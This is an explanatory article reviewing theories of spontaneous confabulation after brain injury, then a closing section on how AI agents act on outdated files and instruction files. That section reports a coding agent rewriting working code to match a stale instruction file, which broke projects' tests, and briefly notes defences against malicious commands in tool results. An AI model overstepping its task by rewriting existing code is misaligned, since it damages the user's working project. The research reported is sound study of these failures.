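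The scans of 22 children aged 10 to 13 are less conclusive. The orbitofrontal cortex was modestly more active in run 2 than in run 1 (p = 0.04 in a one-tailed test), and more active for first appearances than for repetitions. According to the theory, the extra activity should be concentrated in the first appearances in run 2, because only those pictures need filtering. But the gap between first appearances and repetitions was about the same in both runs.

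Run 2 always came second and the children responded more slowly in it, so greater effort could explain the difference between the runs. The theory could still be right, because the researchers averaged over nearly the whole orbitofrontal cortex, which could have hidden an effect confined to its rear part.

### Extinction

Suppose a monkey has learned that there is a peanut under the red cup, and then the experimenter stops putting peanuts there. After finding nothing under the cup a few times, the monkey stops looking there. Psychologists call this extinction.

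Schnider thinks his patients fail at something very similar. The psychiatrist never found the patients she went to see, and the lawyer never found her colleagues or judges, but both went on acting as if they would.

He cites two findings in monkeys. In 1969, Butter showed that lesions of the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex specifically impaired extinction, which damage elsewhere in the prefrontal lobes did not do. In 1981, Rosenkilde and colleagues recorded from single neurons and found that this area is particularly dense in cells that fire when an expected reward does not arrive.

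Schnider hypothesizes that the human brain uses the same signal to mark a memory as not belonging to the present, and he suggests calling the cells "reality neurons". Even sea slugs and fruit flies are capable of extinction learning. If he is right, animals did not need to evolve a new mechanism when they began to accumulate large stores of memories, because they could use an old one.

The most direct test in patients is a 2009 experiment by Nahum and colleagues. Amnesic patients saw two faces and had to predict which one would have a target on its nose. They had to stay with the same face as long as the target kept appearing on it, and switch to the other when it did not.

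According to Schnider's summary, the patients who confused reality learned which face to choose as well as the other amnesic patients did, but had significantly more difficulty switching after the target failed to appear. Across all patients, this difficulty correlated strongly with disorientation, while the other cognitive measures did not.

This task can be given to patients whose amnesia is too severe for the picture test, and they failed it too. As in other lesion studies, though, two functions can fail together because they depend on neighboring tissue, even if neither causes the other.

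The link to extinction also requires an extra assumption. In the task with the faces, the patient expects a target and sees that it is missing. In the picture test, a guitar reminds the patient of an earlier run, but it is not obvious what he expected and did not get. Habiby Alaoui, Adam-Darqué and Schnider (2022), in *Flexible adjustment of anticipations in human outcome processing*, propose that the brain constantly anticipates events, possibly several at a time, and checks whether they occur. If an anticipated event does not occur, the thought of it does not relate to the present. On this view, a memory of the consultations would include an expectation of patients in the waiting room. This is coherent, but it is a hypothesis about everyday thinking, whereas the experiments test only simple choices on a screen.

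### What the signal responds to

Most memories don't lead people to expect a reward, so a reality filter would need a signal that also works when no reward is expected. Schnider reports that the orbitofrontal cortex is active when people monitor neutral outcomes. When an expected neutral outcome fails to occur, the electrical response comes at 200 to 300 milliseconds and looks similar to the one in the picture test.

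Nahum, Gabriel and Schnider (2011), in *Human Processing of Behaviorally Relevant and Irrelevant Absence of Expected Rewards*, separated the disappointment of missing a reward from the need to change behavior. Eighteen healthy people chose which of two colored rectangles hid a gamble, then saw a letter showing the outcome. One letter meant they had chosen correctly and won five cents. Another meant they had chosen correctly but won nothing. A third meant they had won nothing because the gamble was no longer behind that rectangle, so they had to switch.

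Participants found the two unrewarded letters about equally unpleasant and had expected them about equally often, but only the letter that required a switch evoked a distinct pattern at 200 to 300 milliseconds. The pattern's estimated source was the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex.

Habiby Alaoui and colleagues then tested how closely the outcome has to match the expectation. Their 22 participants looked for an object, such as a hat, behind one of two colored squares. In one condition they had to find a particular hat, and in the other any hat counted. Occasionally a different hat appeared.

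When only the particular hat counted, the different hat evoked the early frontal signal, much as an unrelated object did. When any hat would do, the brain's response to the different hat began like its response to an unrelated object, but from about 260 milliseconds on it followed the response to the expected hat. The check evidently adapts very quickly to what the person is looking for. The researchers compare it to entering a room. If you expect a certain person and she is not there, your plans for talking to her no longer apply, but if you only expected some people, anyone will do.

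These experiments support the theory but also raise a problem for it. If the signal simply detected failed expectations, it should also have appeared when expected money was missing, and it did not. Habiby Alaoui and colleagues add that the signal was also absent when an unexpected stimulus had no consequences, and in a 2021 experiment where outcomes were only probable, so a failed expectation did not clearly require a change in behavior. Perhaps the signal has more to do with changing behavior than with tracking reality.

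Schnider's group could reply that a missing five cents does not show that the choice was wrong, because the gamble is still behind the rectangle where it was expected. That seems a fair answer about the missing money. The 2021 result is a bigger problem, because failed expectations in daily life are often ambiguous. For example, if the lawyer does not find her partners in the hallway, they may just be late.

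In the mature version of the theory, Schnider, Nahum and Ptak (2017, *What does extinction have to do with confabulation?*) equate the patients' inability to abandon ideas that are no longer valid with a failure of extinction. They argue that the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex and connected parts of the reward system can signal that an anticipated outcome has not occurred, and that this "presumably" keeps thought and behavior in step with reality. They limit the theory to patients with acute, focal brain damage and exclude the reality confusion of people with degenerative dementia. On the University of Geneva's *Memory and Confabulation* page, the group writes only that the underlying mechanism "seems to be" extinction capacity.

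### Dopamine

If the filter uses the same brain mechanisms as reward processing, drugs that act on the reward system should affect it. Some dopamine-releasing brain cells briefly fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive, so Schnider expected too much dopamine to weaken the filter.

His group gave healthy people a very difficult version of the picture test. The participants took it on L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and on risperidone, which blocks dopamine's effects. L-dopa specifically increased their false positives, the type of error that confabulating patients make.

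Lesion studies cannot provide this kind of experimental evidence because researchers cannot randomly assign brain damage. But a difference between two drugs does not by itself show whether L-dopa made people worse or risperidone made them better. Dopamine also affects movement, motivation and other functions. The result shows that dopamine influences performance on the test, but it does not establish that a dip in dopamine marks a memory as old.

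Schnider suggests that the signal travels along fibers from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dopamine cells, which influence circuits that run from the frontal lobes through deeper structures and back. One such circuit was active when healthy people took a more sensitive version of the picture test.

He also cites Badcock and colleagues, who found in 2005 that schizophrenic patients who were actively hallucinating failed the picture test. Many researchers suspect excess dopamine in schizophrenia, so the finding fits the drug study. But it also suggests that people can fail the test without having the syndrome Schnider designed it for.

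### Conflicting evidence on the location

Most of the evidence for the filter comes from Schnider's own group, and some findings from other groups do not fit easily with the region he proposes. The 2023 review *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* describes a study that scanned 1,140 people while they played for rewards such as money. The medial orbitofrontal cortex responded when they won. The lateral part, further from the midline, responded when they did not, whereas Schnider places the signal for missing outcomes in the medial part.

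Experiments in rodents raise a similar difficulty. According to *Anatomical mapping of whole-brain monosynaptic inputs to the orbitofrontal cortex* (2025), inactivating the lateral part of the orbitofrontal cortex makes animals persist with a choice that is no longer rewarded, while inactivating the medial part makes them better at switching. If the human brain worked in the same way, damage to the medial part should not make people persist with old expectations.

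Neither finding refutes the theory. Schnider's claim is about the rear of the medial region, and the parts of a rodent's orbitofrontal cortex may not match those of a human's. The large scanning study compared winning with not winning, whereas Nahum and colleagues found that the early signal depends on whether a missing reward requires a switch. Still, a scan of eight students and the lesions of a few dozen patients are not enough to settle the location.

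Other groups have recently studied the related problem of how people tell what they see from what they imagine. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, found that imagined and perceived signals mix, and that people judge what is real by how strong the signal is. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, analyze why the problem is hard and offer a roadmap for future experiments. Their work does not test Schnider's filter. A patient who packs her suitcase to go home to her baby is mistaken about whether something she remembers still applies, and she need not be seeing a baby to make that mistake.

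### Why a typical lesion often causes no lasting confusion

Only a minority of people with a typical orbitofrontal lesion confuse reality for any length of time, and Schnider acknowledges that such a lesion does not reliably predict the condition. Damage to this region or its connections may be necessary for the syndrome as he defines it, but it is not sufficient.

He considers whether the location of reality neurons differs between people. Those who become confused may be unlucky enough to have these cells concentrated where aneurysms and head injuries usually cause damage, while other people may have enough of them elsewhere. Genes might influence where the cells are, or how quickly a person can readjust after an injury. He presents these conjectures as open questions.

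Most patients recover, which suggests that either the brain has spare capacity for filtering or other tissue can learn to take over. The same spare capacity might prevent confusion in many people with brain injuries, or limit it to a few days that are mistaken for the ordinary aftermath of the injury. This would also fit the one patient in Schnider's follow-up who never recovered, whose damage was unusually extensive.

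Schnider thinks animal experiments on extinction could answer some of these questions, but these experiments are slow because animals soon lose interest in a task that no longer brings a reward.

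## Other explanations of spontaneous confabulation

A filter that fails before a thought becomes conscious can explain why an old idea feels current, but not obviously why the idea survives a whole day of contrary evidence. Petrenko (2010), in a review of Schnider's book *The Confabulating Mind*, points out that patients consciously overlook blatant contradictions between their memories and their situation, which an early failure alone does not explain. Schnider answers that the patients also fail at extinction. Other researchers suspect that a later check on memories fails, or that the fault lies elsewhere.

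Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Schnider remarks that most other theories are meant to explain why patients tell false stories, whereas he wants to know why they confuse reality. A decade earlier, in *Spontaneous confabulation and the adaptation of thought to ongoing reality*, Schnider (2003) had objected to other researchers treating spontaneous confabulation as a severe form of the false answers that questions provoke. Whether a theory competes with reality filtering therefore depends on which patients its supporters studied.

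### Strategic retrieval

Morris Moscovitch, Asaf Gilboa and their colleagues in Toronto proposed the most serious competing explanation. Their explanation starts from the fact that remembering often takes effort. A question brings a memory to mind automatically, but the person then has to check whether it fits the question and, if it doesn't, keep searching. The Toronto group calls this checking and searching strategic retrieval.

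Suppose a doctor asks an accountant in hospital what he did yesterday. He first thinks of a day at the office, because that is how he has spent most days of his life. A healthy person would remember having been in hospital for a month, reject the idea and think again. If the accountant's strategic retrieval has failed, he accepts the first idea and says he was at work. He could easily act on the same mistake and set off for work the next morning.

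Patients who don't check the content of their memories should also make mistakes about things that have nothing to do with the present. Nahum and colleagues summarize two studies that found such mistakes. In 1997, Moscovitch and Melo gave patients cue words and asked them to describe related personal experiences and historical events. The confabulating patients produced more false details than the other patients. But Moscovitch and Melo classified patients as confabulating by what they said, so many of these patients may have had only momentary confabulations, which Schnider does not claim to explain.

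In 2006, Gilboa and colleagues classified patients by their inappropriate acts, much as Schnider does. They asked the patients to retell fairy tales and Bible stories, and again the confabulators got more of the details wrong. These errors are hard to explain as a failure of reality filtering, because a patient who puts Noah in the lions' den has mixed up two stories rather than confused the past with the present.

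Gilboa and colleagues also gave their patients the two-run picture test and a test of whether they could tell very similar items apart. Some confabulating patients failed both. But the picture test did not predict very well who would confabulate, which suggests that temporal context confusion is not a sufficient cause.

Schnider replies that this result depends on the choice of patients. Gilboa and colleagues chose patients with the same kind of brain injury, regardless of how good their memory was, and Schnider thinks the test may not predict much under those conditions. His group had a similar experience with Alzheimer's patients.

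This defends the test reasonably well but gives less support to the theory. If a failed filter makes people act on old memories, it should do so in patients with mild amnesia too, and some other measure, perhaps the extinction task, should be able to show it.

Schnider also argues that checking content and filtering reality are separate processes, because they evoke different electrical signals in healthy people. But he accepts that failures of both may contribute to confabulation in some patients, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether a failed filter is enough by itself to cause it.

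The Toronto theory has moved closer to Schnider's. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a 2017 trial report by Mónica Triviño and colleagues in Granada, describes a version in which patients can fail at either of two stages. An early, preconscious stage judges how relevant a memory is and produces a "feeling of rightness", and a later stage searches for memories and verifies them. The early stage seems a lot like reality filtering, but it judges whether a memory is relevant to the task at hand, not specifically whether it applies now.

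*Confabulations (II)*, a review of explanatory models, ends with the latest version of strategic retrieval because it can incorporate the useful parts of the other theories. This breadth is appealing, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any confabulating patient will have failed at one of its two stages.

Anatomy does not help much in choosing between the two theories. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, links confabulation to the rear of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Schnider places his filter in roughly the same area, but according to the review, the same link led researchers to propose that the region is critical for strategic retrieval.

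### Source monitoring

Marcia Johnson and her colleagues explain confabulation as a failure of source monitoring, which includes deciding whether something happened or was only imagined. Suppose a patient thinks about phoning his wife and later remembers the thought. If he can't tell that it was only a thought, he will say that he phoned her. Schnider's laboratory has compared source monitoring with reality filtering in healthy people.

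Confabulating patients are bad at identifying where their memories came from. At the start of the Granada trial, Triviño and colleagues asked them whether they had seen, heard or imagined the things they recalled, and whether each item came from the therapist or from themselves. They were right about half the time. But the trial had no comparison group of amnesic patients who did not confabulate, and such patients may do just as badly.

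The evidence against the theory is limited, and the main study is by Johnson herself. In 1997, she and two colleagues compared only one confabulating patient with patients who had frontal lobe damage but did not confabulate, and found that they were all equally poor at source monitoring. They concluded that poor source monitoring may accompany confabulation but cannot be the only cause. Schnider says he found no difference either, but he did not publish those data.

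A better reason to doubt that source monitoring explains patients who act on old memories is that a person can know where a memory comes from and still be wrong about whether it applies. The psychiatrist would have been right to say that her memories of consultations came from her career, but she wrongly thought she still had patients to see.

Schnider suggests that filtering and source monitoring work in sequence. In his model, the brain stores a thought again after filtering it, so a failed filter would also corrupt the information a person later needs to identify the thought's source. If he is right, poor source monitoring is partly a consequence of the disorder.

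### Habits mistaken for single events

Gianfranco Dalla Barba and Valentina La Corte explain confabulation as a disorder of "temporal consciousness", the awareness of something as part of one's own past, present or future. They distinguish it from "knowing consciousness", the awareness of impersonal facts, such as who is president.

*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* argues that temporal consciousness normally picks out single events, such as yesterday's walk along the canal, while knowing consciousness deals with what many events have in common, such as a habit of walking there. Single events leave weaker traces in the brain than habits do. Confabulating patients cannot get at the weaker traces, so their temporal consciousness works with the stronger ones, and they experience a habit as a particular event. For example, when someone asks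 a patient what he did last night, he says that he had dinner at home as usual.

This naturally explains why most confabulations are plausible. In one of the group's studies, less than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or fantastic. A patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who needed treatment. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

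*Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient, TA, whose errors fit the theory well. TA confabulated about personal memories, the current time and place, and the personal future, but not about impersonal facts.

The theories disagree here. If confabulating patients fail to check content in general, they should also get impersonal facts wrong, as they did with the fairy tales and Bible stories, but TA did not. The tasks may explain the difference, because retelling a whole story requires more searching and checking than answering a factual question. Giving both tasks to the same patients would test this.

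Schnider complained in 2013 that supporters of temporal theories had never proposed an experiment to test them. Dalla Barba's group has since run one, in which people studied some items once and others four times. The confabulators tended to judge that they had seen the repeated items only once, but the other amnesic patients did not.

The theory explains confabulations less well when they do not come from habits. The psychiatrist could adopt a false reality after a five-minute discussion, and MG had no known habit of taking friends to hospital. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits the situation, a damaged hippocampus may produce the best available explanation of it. This accounts for the difficult cases, but the theory then no longer predicts what patients will confabulate about.

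Schnider considers the basic idea, that patients put real experiences in the wrong time, "entirely compatible" with reality filtering. Dalla Barba and La Corte, however, criticize reality filtering. They doubt that the brain can verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" in 200 to 300 milliseconds. They also object that Schnider's experiments span at most half an hour, while patients confabulate about events from much longer ago. Finally, they think theories like his treat the frontal lobe as a little person in the head who reads memories and passes on only the true ones.

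The objection about speed is partly mistaken, because Schnider's filter only signals that a memory does not apply now and does not verify what happened at the restaurant. But it is hard to see how the brain can tell that a memory is out of date before working out what the memory is about. Petrenko raises much the same question, and Schnider has no detailed answer.

The other two objections are weaker. The picture test covers a short period, but its score correlates with patients' orientation, so it apparently measures something that matters outside the laboratory. A nerve cell that fires when an expected reward does not arrive needs no little person to operate it. If anything, it is less mysterious than a hippocampus that places information in personal time, as Dalla Barba and La Corte propose.

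### The dispute over the hippocampus

Dalla Barba and La Corte think temporal consciousness depends on the hippocampus. Patients who have completely lost the hippocampus on both sides should therefore be unable to confabulate, because they have no sense of a personal past or future to distort. In their view, confabulation requires a hippocampus that is at least partly intact, but is either damaged itself or receives distorted information from damaged areas elsewhere.

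In support, they cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal lesions, and add 28 patients whose hippocampus was normal. Schnider flatly denies that severe hippocampal damage protects patients from confabulating, and gives the lawyer with limbic encephalitis as one example.

Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that her inflammation was pronounced in the left hippocampus but only mild in the right. They also discuss a 1973 case in which doctors reported confabulation and complete destruction of the limbic lobe, the ring of tissue that includes the hippocampus. They reject this case because the report does not document complete damage to both hippocampi.

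So both sides accept that people with extensive damage to the hippocampus can confabulate. They disagree only about the very rare patients who have no working hippocampus. Dalla Barba and La Corte deserve credit for saying that confabulation after complete destruction of both hippocampi would count against their model.

But even if no such patient is ever found, that would not show that the hippocampus generates confabulations. A patient who can barely recall any personal memories has little to mistake for the present, so the result would be fairly easy to reconcile with Schnider's theory.

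### Executive failure

An older explanation attributes confabulation to amnesia combined with executive failure. On this view, amnesia takes away the correct memory, and poor planning and self-control allow a wrong one through. Researchers have found that brain-injured patients with worse executive functions confabulate more, and that a few individual patients stopped confabulating as their executive functions recovered.

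Schnider's group compared spontaneous confabulators with other patients who had about equally severe amnesia, and found no difference in executive functions. This does not contradict the earlier findings, because in a mixed group the patients with the largest injuries will tend to have the worst memory, the worst planning and the most confabulations, even if poor planning does not contribute to confabulation. Most of the earlier studies also counted patients' false statements and did not examine their behavior. Executive failure may well increase the number of false answers a patient gives, but many amnesic patients with executive failure do not try to leave for work.

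### Gap-filling and invented names

To test the early clinicians' idea that confabulations fill gaps in memory, Schnider's group asked patients about things that do not exist. The questions included "Who is Princess Lolita?" and others about a place called Bleumont and an object called a watercove. No one has memories of these things, so a patient who tends to fill gaps should invent an answer. Nahum and colleagues mixed 15 such questions with 15 about real people, places and things.

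Schnider reports that spontaneous confabulators showed no special tendency to invent answers. The individual scores from 2012 are a little less clear. Three of the seven spontaneous confabulators who took the test invented at least one answer, compared with one of the 17 patients who were neither spontaneous nor fantastic confabulators. With so few patients, the difference could be due to chance. The other four spontaneous confabulators invented none, so people can evidently act on a false reality without feeling a need to fill gaps. The man with the story about the helicopter and the soldiers invented five answers.

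Gap-filling seems to explain some momentary confabulations. Patients who invented more answers to questions about nonexistent things also gave more false answers on the confabulation questionnaire. The early clinicians were probably right about some of their patients, but not about those who acted on their confabulations, for example by packing a suitcase.

### Wishful thinking

Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues found that confabulations tend to be more pleasant than reality, and suggested that patients' wishes influence what they remember. This explanation is appealing because a retired woman in hospital with brain damage might well prefer to be a working psychiatrist with a reception to host.

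But many false realities are unpleasant, like that of the man in Nahum and colleagues' study who thought he had to bury his wife and daughter. Schnider also suggests that where a positive bias exists, the brain damage could cause it, because the lesions often affect the reward system.

Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tested whether pleasant content affects the filter itself. Nineteen healthy people took the two-run test with photographs of landscapes, animals, objects and people, half pleasant and half neutral. Participants were slightly slower and less accurate with the pleasant pictures in both runs, and these pictures changed electrical activity over the front of the head. But the signal that marks filtering in the second run was about equally strong for both kinds of picture.

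The experiment makes it less likely that pleasant memories pass through a healthy filter more easily, but it provides little evidence about wishes. A photograph of a pretty landscape is not something a person hopes is true, and the participants had no illness to wish away. They also answered correctly about 96% of the time in the second run, which left few errors to compare. Liverani and colleagues did not test unpleasant pictures, and they accept that motivation may influence what patients confabulate about and how much they talk about it. Fotopoulou's theory and Schnider's can both be true if wishes help to select an idea and a failed filter lets the patient act on it.

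### A treatment that corrects every error

Until 2017, Triviño and colleagues knew of only two reports of treatment for confabulation, each describing a single patient treated for about three months. They designed a much shorter treatment and tested it on 20 patients at a hospital in Granada. All the patients had confabulated for at least three months without improving, and all acted on their confabulations. Those who could walk tried to leave or go to work. Some who were paralyzed on one side tried to get up to do the housework.

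Ten patients received nine sessions over three weeks, while the other ten waited. In each session, a patient studied 12 items, such as words, news stories or family photographs, and tried to recall them immediately and again ten minutes later. After each attempt, the therapist went through every error and showed the original item again, so that the patient had no grounds to dispute the correction. She also told patients to think before answering and to give no answer rather than guess.

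The researchers counted confabulations in separate sessions with new material and without feedback.

| Average per patient | Treated: before | Treated: after | Waiting: before | Waiting: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

Five of the waiting patients later received the treatment, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11.0. Outside the sessions, nine of the ten treated patients stopped acting on their confabulations, according to relatives and therapists. All ten waiting patients kept acting on theirs until they were treated or left the study.

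Chance is unlikely to explain such a large improvement, and the waiting group makes spontaneous recovery unlikely too. But the trial was not randomized. The researchers first assigned patients in sequence and later by where they lived, so that patients from the city waited and those from other towns received the treatment at once. The therapist knew which group each patient was in, and the waiting patients got no comparable attention. Triviño and colleagues also analyzed the first 12 patients before deciding to recruit more. Only five patients took part in a later follow-up, and the three retested after three months averaged 14.7 confabulations.

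The trial seems at first to contradict Schnider's advice against constantly correcting patients, but Triviño and colleagues agree that arguments with relatives often fail and can even make matters worse. A relative can seldom prove a patient wrong on the spot, whereas the therapist could put the photograph back on the screen every time.

The results count against two of the older explanations. Neither recall on standard memory tests nor performance on any executive test improved significantly, although planning came close. Yet confabulations fell by almost three quarters, which is odd if amnesia and executive failure together caused them. If the patients had been filling gaps, the advice not to guess should have made them stay silent more often. Instead, they gave more correct answers.

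The strategic retrieval explanation fits the results best. Triviño and colleagues argue that nobody could rebuild a destroyed brain function in three weeks, so the patients must still have been able to check their memories but had not been doing so. An early fault in retrieval brings one memory to mind without any competing ones, so the patient feels no doubt and doesn't check it. On this interpretation, the treatment taught patients to doubt their memories but may not have repaired the early fault, so they could also have a broken filter.

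These patients learned from correction within nine sessions, which is also in some tension with Schnider's idea that patients cannot give up expectations that repeatedly fail. People with that problem should be slow to learn from being wrong. Schnider could answer that a therapist's explicit correction works through conscious reasoning and does not require extinction.

He could also say that these patients were different from his. Ten of the 20 had had strokes in the territory of the right middle cerebral artery, and only three had the type of aneurysm that is most common in his studies. All 20 also mistook strangers for people they knew. But they acted on their confabulations, which is his own criterion for spontaneous confabulation. In at least two of them, scans showed bleeding toward the back of the right hemisphere, far from the orbitofrontal cortex. If these patients had the same syndrome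 as his, they are evidence against his claim that localized damage always involves that region or its direct connections. The trial did not include the picture test or the extinction task, so we can't tell whether the patients' filters had failed.

### What would tell the two main theories apart

To decide between reality filtering and strategic retrieval, researchers would need patients who fail one kind of test and pass the other. They could recruit amnesic patients with about equally poor memory and give each of them the two-run test, the extinction task and a test of content, such as retelling fairy tales. Ward staff who do not know the results would record which patients act on false beliefs about the present.

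Suppose some patients keep leaving for work and fail both the two-run test and the extinction task, but retell the stories as accurately as other amnesic patients. Schnider's theory could explain their behavior, but a general failure to check content could not. Now suppose other patients also keep leaving for work and garble the stories, but pass both of Schnider's tests. Something other than a failed filter would have to be causing their confusion. If both kinds of patient exist, the syndrome has more than one cause.

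Patients who fail both of Schnider's tests but remain oriented and stay in hospital would also be informative, because they would show that a failed filter is not enough to cause spontaneous confabulation. The Toronto group could explain them by a later check that catches the error. Triviño and colleagues propose recording brain activity before and after the Granada treatment, which could reveal such a check within one patient. If a patient stops leaving for work while the early filtering signal remains abnormal, a later check has probably started catching the error.

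## Outdated files, prices and task status in an agent's context

Researchers who study confabulating patients have to infer from scans and test scores which step of remembering has gone wrong. An agent's mistakes are easier to trace, because its context is text that people can read afterwards to find the old value, when it became outdated, and which output relied on it.

### How a reading goes out of date

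Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, asked an agent to maintain the code of a small online shop. The agent read in the shop's files that orders of 100 or more shipped free, and its software added what it had read to its context. The threshold in the file then dropped to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When the agent was later asked whether an order of 60 qualified for free shipping, it answered no, although the order qualified under the new threshold.

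The agent had read the file accurately and was right that 60 is less than 100. Its only mistake was to treat the number as current. Nothing in the context showed that it was out of date.

Liu and colleagues define a stale reading formally. Let *o* be what the agent saw when it read a source R, such as a file. At a later step *j*, *o* is stale if it is still in the context and differs from what the agent would see if it read R again:

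stale(*o*, *j*) ⟺ *o* is in the context at step *j*, and *o* ≠ read<sub>*j*</sub>(R)

By this definition, a reading becomes stale when the file changes, whether that happens two seconds or a month after the agent read it. A stale reading doesn't always lead to an error. An order of 120 qualifies for free shipping under either threshold, so the agent would have answered correctly.

### Forty questions with a changed file

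Liu and colleagues then built a test in which some of what the agent reads always goes out of date. They took 40 questions that require facts from several documents and saved the documents as files. In each set of files, they replaced at least one important sentence with a plausible false one, for example by changing a year. As soon as the agent read the false sentence, the test software restored the true one. The agent could search and read the files any number of times before answering.

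The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files never change | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Files change, no warning | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Files change, short alert | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Files change, agent must view the differences before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Files change, software repairs the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

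Without a warning, the models had no evidence that anything had changed, so their low scores do not show that they weighed evidence badly. The test may even understate the problem. Its questions are about public facts, and a model may have learned some of the answers in training, which it could not do for a private company's shipping threshold.

The alert was a one-line notice that a specific file had been modified. It helped mainly when the agent responded by reopening the file. In the runs with GLM 5.2, the agent answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases in which it reopened the file. When it did not, it was right in 2 of 8 cases if the alert had appeared during its work, and in 4 of 14 if the alert had appeared only as it was about to answer.

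The last row of the table shows the researchers' own remedy, a program called Concord. It records which part of which file the agent read each time. If someone edits that part, Concord checks how much has changed. After a small edit, it replaces the old text in the agent's context with the new text. After a larger one, it removes the old text and requires the agent to read the file again. Across the three models, Concord used 46% fewer tokens than making the agent view the differences.

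The perfect scores are less surprising given that Concord removes the old value before the model can use it, so the model's task is almost the same as when the files never change. The prototype detects only edits made through one editing tool, so it would miss a change that a colleague made in another program. It also does not correct anything the agent has derived from the old reading. If the agent had already written "customers pay for shipping below 100" into a plan, Concord would update the reading but not the plan.

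### Old copies of code

Agents can also lose track of their own changes. In a programming example from *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), an agent read a file for speech recognition and edited it. It then tried to replace a passage it remembered from its first reading, but this second edit failed because the first had already removed that passage. The agent could have worked out the file's current contents by combining the old copy with the first edit, since both were in its context.

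Agents often reread files, which can protect them from such errors but fills up the context. Zheng and colleagues examined 3,207 file reads by Claude Sonnet 4 and found that 834 (26%) were of files the agent had already read. Agents reread files because the first copy was outdated, because it was far back in a long context, or to check an edit. Each reread adds another copy, so the context can contain both old and new versions of a file.

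CORVUS, the system that gives the paper its name, keeps file contents out of the agent's history. When the agent opens a file, the software only adds its name to a list. Before each output, the software fetches every file on the list and puts the current contents at the end of the prompt. The prompt therefore contains at most one copy of each file, current at the start of each round. Unlike Concord, CORVUS does not need to detect changes. Fetching local files takes little work, and the lists were short, averaging about three to eight files.

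Zheng and colleagues tested CORVUS on 573 programming tasks with four models from 2025. Repeated readings fell by 22% to 86%. The savings were largest with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which on one of the two task sets averaged 28 rounds per task instead of 45 and cost $2.62 per task instead of $5.27. But the share of tasks solved hardly changed, rising by about one percentage point for three models and falling by about one point for the fourth.

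In these tasks, outdated copies seem to have wasted time and money more than they prevented correct solutions. This is probably because an edit to a passage that no longer exists produces an error message, and the agent then looks at the file again. The agent in the shop got no error message when it gave the wrong answer about shipping. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how much of the saving came from avoiding stale copies and how much from shorter prompts.

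Software that flags outdated readings can also reject valid ones. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) describes an agent that opened a source file while working on SymPy, a mathematics library. The memory software recorded a new version of the file and invalidated five earlier tool results, but the researchers compared digital fingerprints of the full contents and found that the file had not changed. This is a single case, and they do not estimate how common such false alarms are. Concord should avoid this particular error because it uses a fingerprint of the contents as the version number.

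### Instruction files that nobody updates

Agents also rely on instruction files that people write for them. A programming team may write "Use print() for progress messages" in such a file, later switch all its code to another method called logging, and forget to update the line.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found outdated lines in the instruction files of large, active projects. Supabase, a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web interfaces. For 13 days afterwards, a file for agents still described the dashboard as using React 18 and advised against the new version's patterns. In the project for Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, an instruction file contained for 24 days an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. Xu and Wu also cite a survey of 441 company code repositories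 in which teams had never modified 73.8% of their AI configuration files after adding them.

To measure what agents do in this situation, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently followed one set of conventions and the instruction file asked for another. The agents had to add a feature, which required four or five choices between the two. For each kind of convention, the option used in the code and the option requested in the instructions were swapped in some projects, so a model's preference for one option could not explain the results. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol.

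The agents followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the existing code in only 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In one reply it said four existing modules violated the instruction file, as if the code were at fault. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

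Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, instructing the agent to follow the existing code whenever it conflicted with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. With this instruction, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices and no longer rewrote existing code. The tests passed in all 160 runs, compared with 89.4% of runs without the added sentence.

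So Claude Code, at least, had noticed that the two sources differed and had given the file precedence. Xu and Wu attribute this to how models learn to rank their inputs. Developers train models to obey instructions from users and to be wary of commands in tool results, so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction and the code as a tool result. Claude Code also introduces the file with the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior". This emphasis is probably not decisive, because Codex CLI adds no such text and followed the file even more often.

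The experiment fits this explanation but does not rule out another. "Use print()" is worded as a command, so an agent might obey it wherever it appeared. Xu and Wu could test this by giving agents the same line as a tool result, or by rewording it as a description, such as "our code uses print()".

The agents' choice was also more reasonable than it looks from the percentages. The feature requests did not mention conventions, and a team that has just decided to change its conventions may well update the instruction file before the code. The file is then right and the code out of date, and the added sentence would make the agent ignore the new policy. Xu and Wu studied only projects in which the file was the outdated source.

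### Prices

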